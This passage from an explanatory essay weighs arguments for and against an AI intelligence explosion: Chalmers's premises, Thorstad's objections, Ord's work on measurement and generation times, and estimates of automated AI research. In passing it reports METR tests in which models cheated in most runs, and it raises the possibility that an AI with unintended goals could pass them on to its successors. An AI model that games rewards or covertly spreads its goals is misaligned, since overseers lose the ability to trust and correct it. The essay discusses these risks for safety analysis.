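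The results on incoherence bear more on whether the thesis matters, because the thesis is about machines with final goals and would hardly apply to a machine whose behaviour followed no stable goal. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives some support to Müller and Cannon's doubt that every intelligent machine would have a fixed goal.

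But developers have strong reasons to reduce variance, because customers want agents that can finish long projects. One way is to average several answers. Averaging 32 answers should reduce the variance to about a thirty-second of the original, while leaving the bias unchanged. An agent can't average actions that it takes only once, such as sending an email, but it could check a plan many times before acting. Any machine able to run a long campaign to gain power would already have to correct its own errors well.

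The tasks in the study also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe there was no meaningful gap between what the tests rewarded and what people wanted. Cheating arises where the two differ. In METR's tests, cheating occurred in 70% to 95% of runs whatever the instructions, which looks much more like bias than variance. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of error will dominate as models improve. Greater ability could remove random mistakes and failures to learn what training rewards, but leave a machine that reliably pursues a badly chosen reward.

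## What singularity arguments need from a measure of intelligence

A machine that reliably pursued a badly chosen reward would be more dangerous if it could also build successors more capable than itself. According to arguments for a singularity, machines will repeatedly build more capable successors, and according to most of them, progress will also speed up as a result. These two predictions depend on different assumptions about how to measure intelligence.

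### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers gives the argument three premises: people will build human-level AI within centuries, machines more intelligent than anyone alive will follow within decades, and superintelligence will follow within decades of that. Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

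Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

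The second premise requires what he calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't help, since a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve the learning procedure or let it run for longer.

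The third premise is Good's explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, machines will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first one. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence will level off about 21% above where it started.

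Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. His main reason for expecting proportionate returns is the example of Alan Turing. He says a fairly small advantage in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

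### An explosion without "intelligence"

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It uses two abilities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with *G*. *H* is an ability that people care about, and it rises whenever *G* rises far enough. If people can create a machine with more *G* than they have, *G* will explode and *H* will rise with it. For example, *G* might be programming skill and *H* some kind of scientific reasoning.

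This version makes clear that an explosion in one ability matters only if other abilities follow. Chalmers thinks gains in programming skill are more likely to improve a machine's ability to do science than its ability to be happy. *H* doesn't have to rise in the self-improving machines, as long as they become better at building other machines that have it. If the common factor in benchmark scores reflects a single underlying ability, other abilities should follow.

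Chalmers avoids defining intelligence, but he still needs a measure of *G*, because "proportionate" refers to ratios. Suppose four successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some measure of programming skill. Each has twice its maker's score, so the gains are proportionate. If skill is instead measured by the base-2 logarithm of these scores, the machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their order is unchanged, but the gains are now 100%, 50% and 33%, which looks like diminishing returns.

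Chalmers acknowledges that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, and he proposes using only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. But intuition doesn't help much in choosing between a measure and its logarithm. It would be safer to state the conclusion in terms of a task, such as designing an effective vaccine in a day, and ask whether any machine in the series would ever manage it. On either scale, the scores of the four machines above rise by at least a fixed amount each time, so they would eventually pass any level if the pattern continued. The argument needs that, but it doesn't need proportionate gains.

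### Thinking faster and thinking better

Machines could also improve by thinking faster. Ord describes the standard example, which Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, published in 1985. Computing speeds have doubled about every two years through the work of human engineers. Suppose machines take over that work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that half a year. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, so within four years computing speed passes every finite level.

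In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter distinguishes this speed explosion from an intelligence explosion by asking what people inside and outside it would observe. He imagines a society of minds that run as software. If the computer speeds up everything in that society, including the clocks and the inhabitants' thoughts, the insiders notice only that the outside world slows down. Outsiders see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. The insiders have become faster, but they have no more reason than before to think themselves clever. If one mind speeds up and its surroundings do not, however, it has longer to consider each decision and may well make better ones.

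In Solomonoff's example, the machines and outsiders would also see different kinds of growth. By the machines' clocks, every doubling takes two years of work, so they would experience steady exponential growth that never ended, while outsiders would see an infinite increase in four years. Whether people would have time to respond depends on the outsiders' clock.

A speed explosion doesn't require any increase in intelligence, but the two could happen together. Chalmers supposes that each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. Speed and intelligence would then both pass every finite level within four years, if the laws of physics allowed it.

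### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad mainly doubts that growth could be so fast for so long. Exponential growth can be slow, since at 2% a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Writers on the singularity therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

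World population shows the risk of extending such curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), they dated the resulting singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. On that date, there were a little over eight billion people, and population growth had been slowing for decades.

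Thorstad expects AI progress to slow down too, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Using machines as researchers wouldn't remove this problem, because the remaining ideas are themselves harder to find.

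He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous but the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Physical limits are another obstacle. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He argues that a prediction this extreme needs very strong evidence.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, defend both a weak and a strong version of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, has better arguments for it, and is less exposed to objections like Thorstad's. They also use evidence from machine learning to argue that even strong growth assumptions are plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to critics. It calls the most extreme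 scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

Thorstad's own argument allows for the weak version. He grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and objects instead to claims of growth over many orders of magnitude.

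### Equations for explosive growth

Diminishing returns slow growth, but whether they prevent an explosion depends on how strong they are. Ord begins with an equation that many models of self-improvement use:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

Here *A* is a measure of a machine's capability, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* determines how much a more capable machine speeds up progress. If *r* is 0, capability does not affect the rate, and growth is linear. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate, and growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, as in Solomonoff's example.

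Recent models obtain *r* from a theory of research by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress also depends on the amount of research labour, *L*:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

The number *δ* is each researcher's productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 because people working at the same time get in one another's way and duplicate work. The parameter *β* is greater than 0 because ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect.

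But suppose the researchers are AI systems and *A* measures how efficiently they use computers. A fixed stock of computers, *C*, then supplies labour equal to *C* × *A*. Substituting this for *L* gives the first equation again, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is therefore singular in this model whenever *λ* exceeds *β*. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.6, ideas keep getting harder to find, but *r* is 1.2 because the supply of labour grows faster than the difficulty.

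Researchers often summarise the balance as the returns to research effort, *λ*/*β*, which is greater than 1 in exactly the same cases. It is roughly the number of times that efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Thorstad's own example, computer chips, gives a surprisingly high figure. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, so companies needed about eighteen times the effort to keep doubling the number of transistors every two years. Effort doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled more than twenty times, which implies returns of about five. Ideas were getting harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent an explosion if the chips had been doing the research. The size of atoms and the cost of factories are better reasons to doubt that Solomonoff's process would go far.

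### More labour or more intelligence?

These models avoid the problem of measuring intelligence because *A* is efficiency, which can be measured as work done per unit of computation. Ord points out that they therefore describe an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. The same computers run more and more automated researchers, whose ability stays the same. He regards this as a lower bound on what could happen, because the machines could also use some of their labour to make themselves more intelligent. Nobody has yet properly modelled this increase in intelligence.

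The value of this extra labour is uncertain. In an online discussion of his paper, Kirk-Giannini imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that kept hiring real people, by contrast, would have to accept increasingly less talented researchers. He concluded that doubling the number of machine researchers would roughly double their total effort. A critic replied that a few Avas would be useful, but a company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots.

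Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, raises a stronger objection to counting labour in this way. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If a machine can't do some research tasks, a million copies of it can't do them either. On this view, an explosion needs machines to do more kinds of task as well as do the same tasks more efficiently.

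### Why the length of each cycle matters

The equations above also treat progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it largely determines whether growth can be singular.

Suppose capability starts at 2, and each cycle adds the square of the current level. The levels are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and the next is more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but if every cycle takes a year, capability is still finite at every date. In the continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>2</sup>, with the same starting level and time measured in years, capability reaches infinity after six months.

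To reach infinity at a finite date, machines would have to complete infinitely many cycles of improvement before then. A fixed generation time therefore rules out singular growth, however large the improvements are. The cycles would have to keep getting shorter, and quickly enough that their total time is finite. Solomonoff's times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, meet this condition. The times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they don't allow a singularity.

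The size of each improvement matters much less. If the cycle times have a finite total, adding the same small amount in every cycle produces singular growth. The amounts can even shrink, as long as their total has no limit. Improvements of any size can't produce singular growth if the total of the cycle times is infinite.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might improve the software tools around it in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably run out if nothing else changed.

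He thinks it more plausible that the growth rate will rise at first, as machines take over more of the research and cycles get shorter. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth would settle into an exponential much faster than today's. Eventually capability would approach a ceiling and level off. In the first phase, a measure of capability might rise by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Even if that pattern continued forever, capability would be finite at every date, though an economist using the standard equation might infer that a singularity was coming.

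Observations over a limited period can't establish whether growth is singular, because that depends on the rest of the growth curve. Thorstad raises a similar objection to Chalmers's use of Turing. The objection applies equally to sceptics who measure low returns now and conclude that returns will never rise, although Ord still counts such measurements as some evidence.

### When the infinity belongs to the measure

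Past progress can even look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of winning. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments, that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and modelling oil reserves. But the gains in chess and Go look linear only because the study used Elo ratings, and the scales used for the other tasks would each need checking too.

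Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks defenders of the singularity to say what they are measuring. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent. Anyone who accepts that figure has to explain why a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person should have extraordinary powers, when the 33-million-fold increase had more modest effects.

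A measure can even reach infinity when nothing extraordinary has happened. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right attempts ten tasks per failure, on average. At 99% it attempts 100, and at 99.9% it attempts 1,000. At 100% it never fails, so the number of tasks per failure is infinite. Measured this way, the system has reached a singularity, although it has only gone from very good to perfect.

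Ord compares this to a mistake physicists once made about black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its outer edge, the event horizon. Decades later, physicists established that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates. A better choice removed it, but no choice removed the infinity at the centre.

The same problem affects one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that the model completes with 50% probability. According to Tadepalli, the horizon of the leading models has doubled every four to seven months.

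A simple model shows how a time horizon could become infinite. Suppose a machine makes one fatal mistake, on average, for every ten hours of human work it attempts, and is equally likely to make it at any point. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a human about seven hours. Halving its rate of mistakes doubles this horizon to about 14 hours, and removing the mistakes makes it infinite. But the machine would still be limited to the kinds of task in the test.

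*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes METR's measure as "unbounded" and says it avoids the problem that models soon get full marks on ordinary benchmarks. But Ord notes that METR's tasks take at most 16 hours, and METR says the current version can't estimate longer horizons. He argues that even with an endless supply of longer tasks, a model with an infinite horizon might lack creativity, or be unable to learn from a few examples or keep learning on the job. Another system might also solve much harder problems with much less computation. The horizon measures how long a machine can work without failing, not how fast it works, so a rising horizon doesn't imply that research cycles are getting shorter.

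### What does not depend on the scale

Some conclusions stay the same when the measure changes. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one of them grows without bound, the other does too. Odds of winning at chess and Elo ratings are similar in this sense. If one would reach infinity by a certain date, so would the other. People who use similar measures therefore agree on whether growth is singular, even if they disagree on whether it is linear, exponential or something faster.

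This removes part of Chalmers's difficulty. He worried that his argument would succeed on one measure and fail on its logarithm, but a true singularity on one of those measures is also a singularity on the other. The choice of measure does matter for the weaker claim that growth is faster than exponential, since an explosion on one scale can look like steady progress on the other.

The agreement doesn't extend to measures that have a maximum. The Legg–Hutter score can never exceed 1, so growth on that scale can't be singular, however capable the machines become. The agreement also doesn't extend to measures of different things. A machine might use computation ever more efficiently and still be poor at work that has no clear right answer, because much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even a completed singularity in efficiency wouldn't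 make such a machine better than people at everything. Chalmers's argument would still require other abilities to rise along with *G*.

### How far machines have automated AI research

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. Ord mentions systems that help write their successors' code, find better ways to train neural networks, and run experiments by themselves. AI companies say this has sped up their research, but Tadepalli points out that they report different statistics and that it is unclear which would help forecast an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has "only just begun" and that nobody knows when obstacles will start to slow it.

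*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) concludes that productivity gains from automating AI R&D have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close. It finds that diminishing returns would probably not prevent one, though the data are limited and the models simple. The evidence on whether a shortage of computers would prevent one is mixed.

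Tadepalli's paper, from October, gives the most detailed estimate. The question is whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of computers and human researchers stayed fixed. For that to happen, efficiency, the amount of research that machines do with each unit of computation, has to rise fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Capability, which here means the share of research tasks that machines can do at all, also has to rise fast enough, or the tasks that still need people will limit the overall pace. If capability rises without efficiency, machines have to spread the same amount of work over more tasks.

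Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research effort that has to be greater than 1:

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both central estimates pass, though the one for efficiency only barely does, and both ranges include values that fail. Tadepalli repeatedly drew random values for all the uncertain quantities, and an explosion followed in 49% of cases. The result depended most on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

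The estimate for capability relies on METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that, among very long tasks, the share that are at least a given length falls by a constant factor each time that length doubles. On this assumption, the share of research that only people can do shrinks steadily as the horizon rises. If machines can't do some research for reasons other than its length, such as because it requires creativity, the estimate will exaggerate their progress. But the central estimate for capability would have to fall by more than two-thirds before capability became the tighter limit.

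The model also leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments, counting only those that run AI researchers, and it has no generation time. In Tadepalli's equations, growth that keeps accelerating always ends in a singularity, but Ord's argument implies that it would not if generations had a minimum length. The 49% is therefore better read as a rough chance that progress would accelerate under its own power than as the chance of a mathematical singularity. Capability in the model also never exceeds 100%, even when the underlying level of technology becomes infinite, so growth in the model can be singular on one measure and not on another.

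*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a survey on a related question in which the median AI researcher gave a lower figure, a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high level of intelligence. The report also says that good estimates of the returns to AI research are hard to obtain, which helps explain why informed people disagree so much.

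### Dangers that do not need a singularity

Ord argues that automated research could be dangerous even if it only multiplied the speed of progress by a constant. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it would with human researchers alone, each year would bring a decade of advances. The shape of the progress curve would stay the same, and the argument does not depend on whether intelligence is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

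In Thorstad's example of a bottleneck, nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, so the whole gets done ten times as fast. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence would rise a thousandfold in 18 months, but it does not rule out a decade of progress in a year. Diminishing returns would reduce the speed-up over time, though perhaps not in the first few years.

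Faster progress would leave less time for work that reduces risk. Safety research might speed up too, but deliberation within companies, legislation and public understanding probably would not speed up as much. Each new model could also be a much larger advance on the last. At present, people can learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do before more capable ones arrive. They could not do this if developers went straight from weak systems to very powerful ones.

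The gap between competitors would widen too. A company six months behind the leader today has six months of progress at the human rate to make up. If both followed the same path ten times as fast, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the human rate. That might give the leader a decisive advantage, or lead governments to fear that it would.

Automating research also creates a danger that depends on who does the research rather than how fast it goes. Even a single AI system with unintended goals could deliberately pass them on to every system it helped to build, and its successors could do the same.

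Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Companies could measure these by recording dates, without first agreeing on what intelligence is. He also mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. Those policies would need a measure of capability, but performance on specified tasks, such as finding security flaws or completing a research project without help, would be enough.
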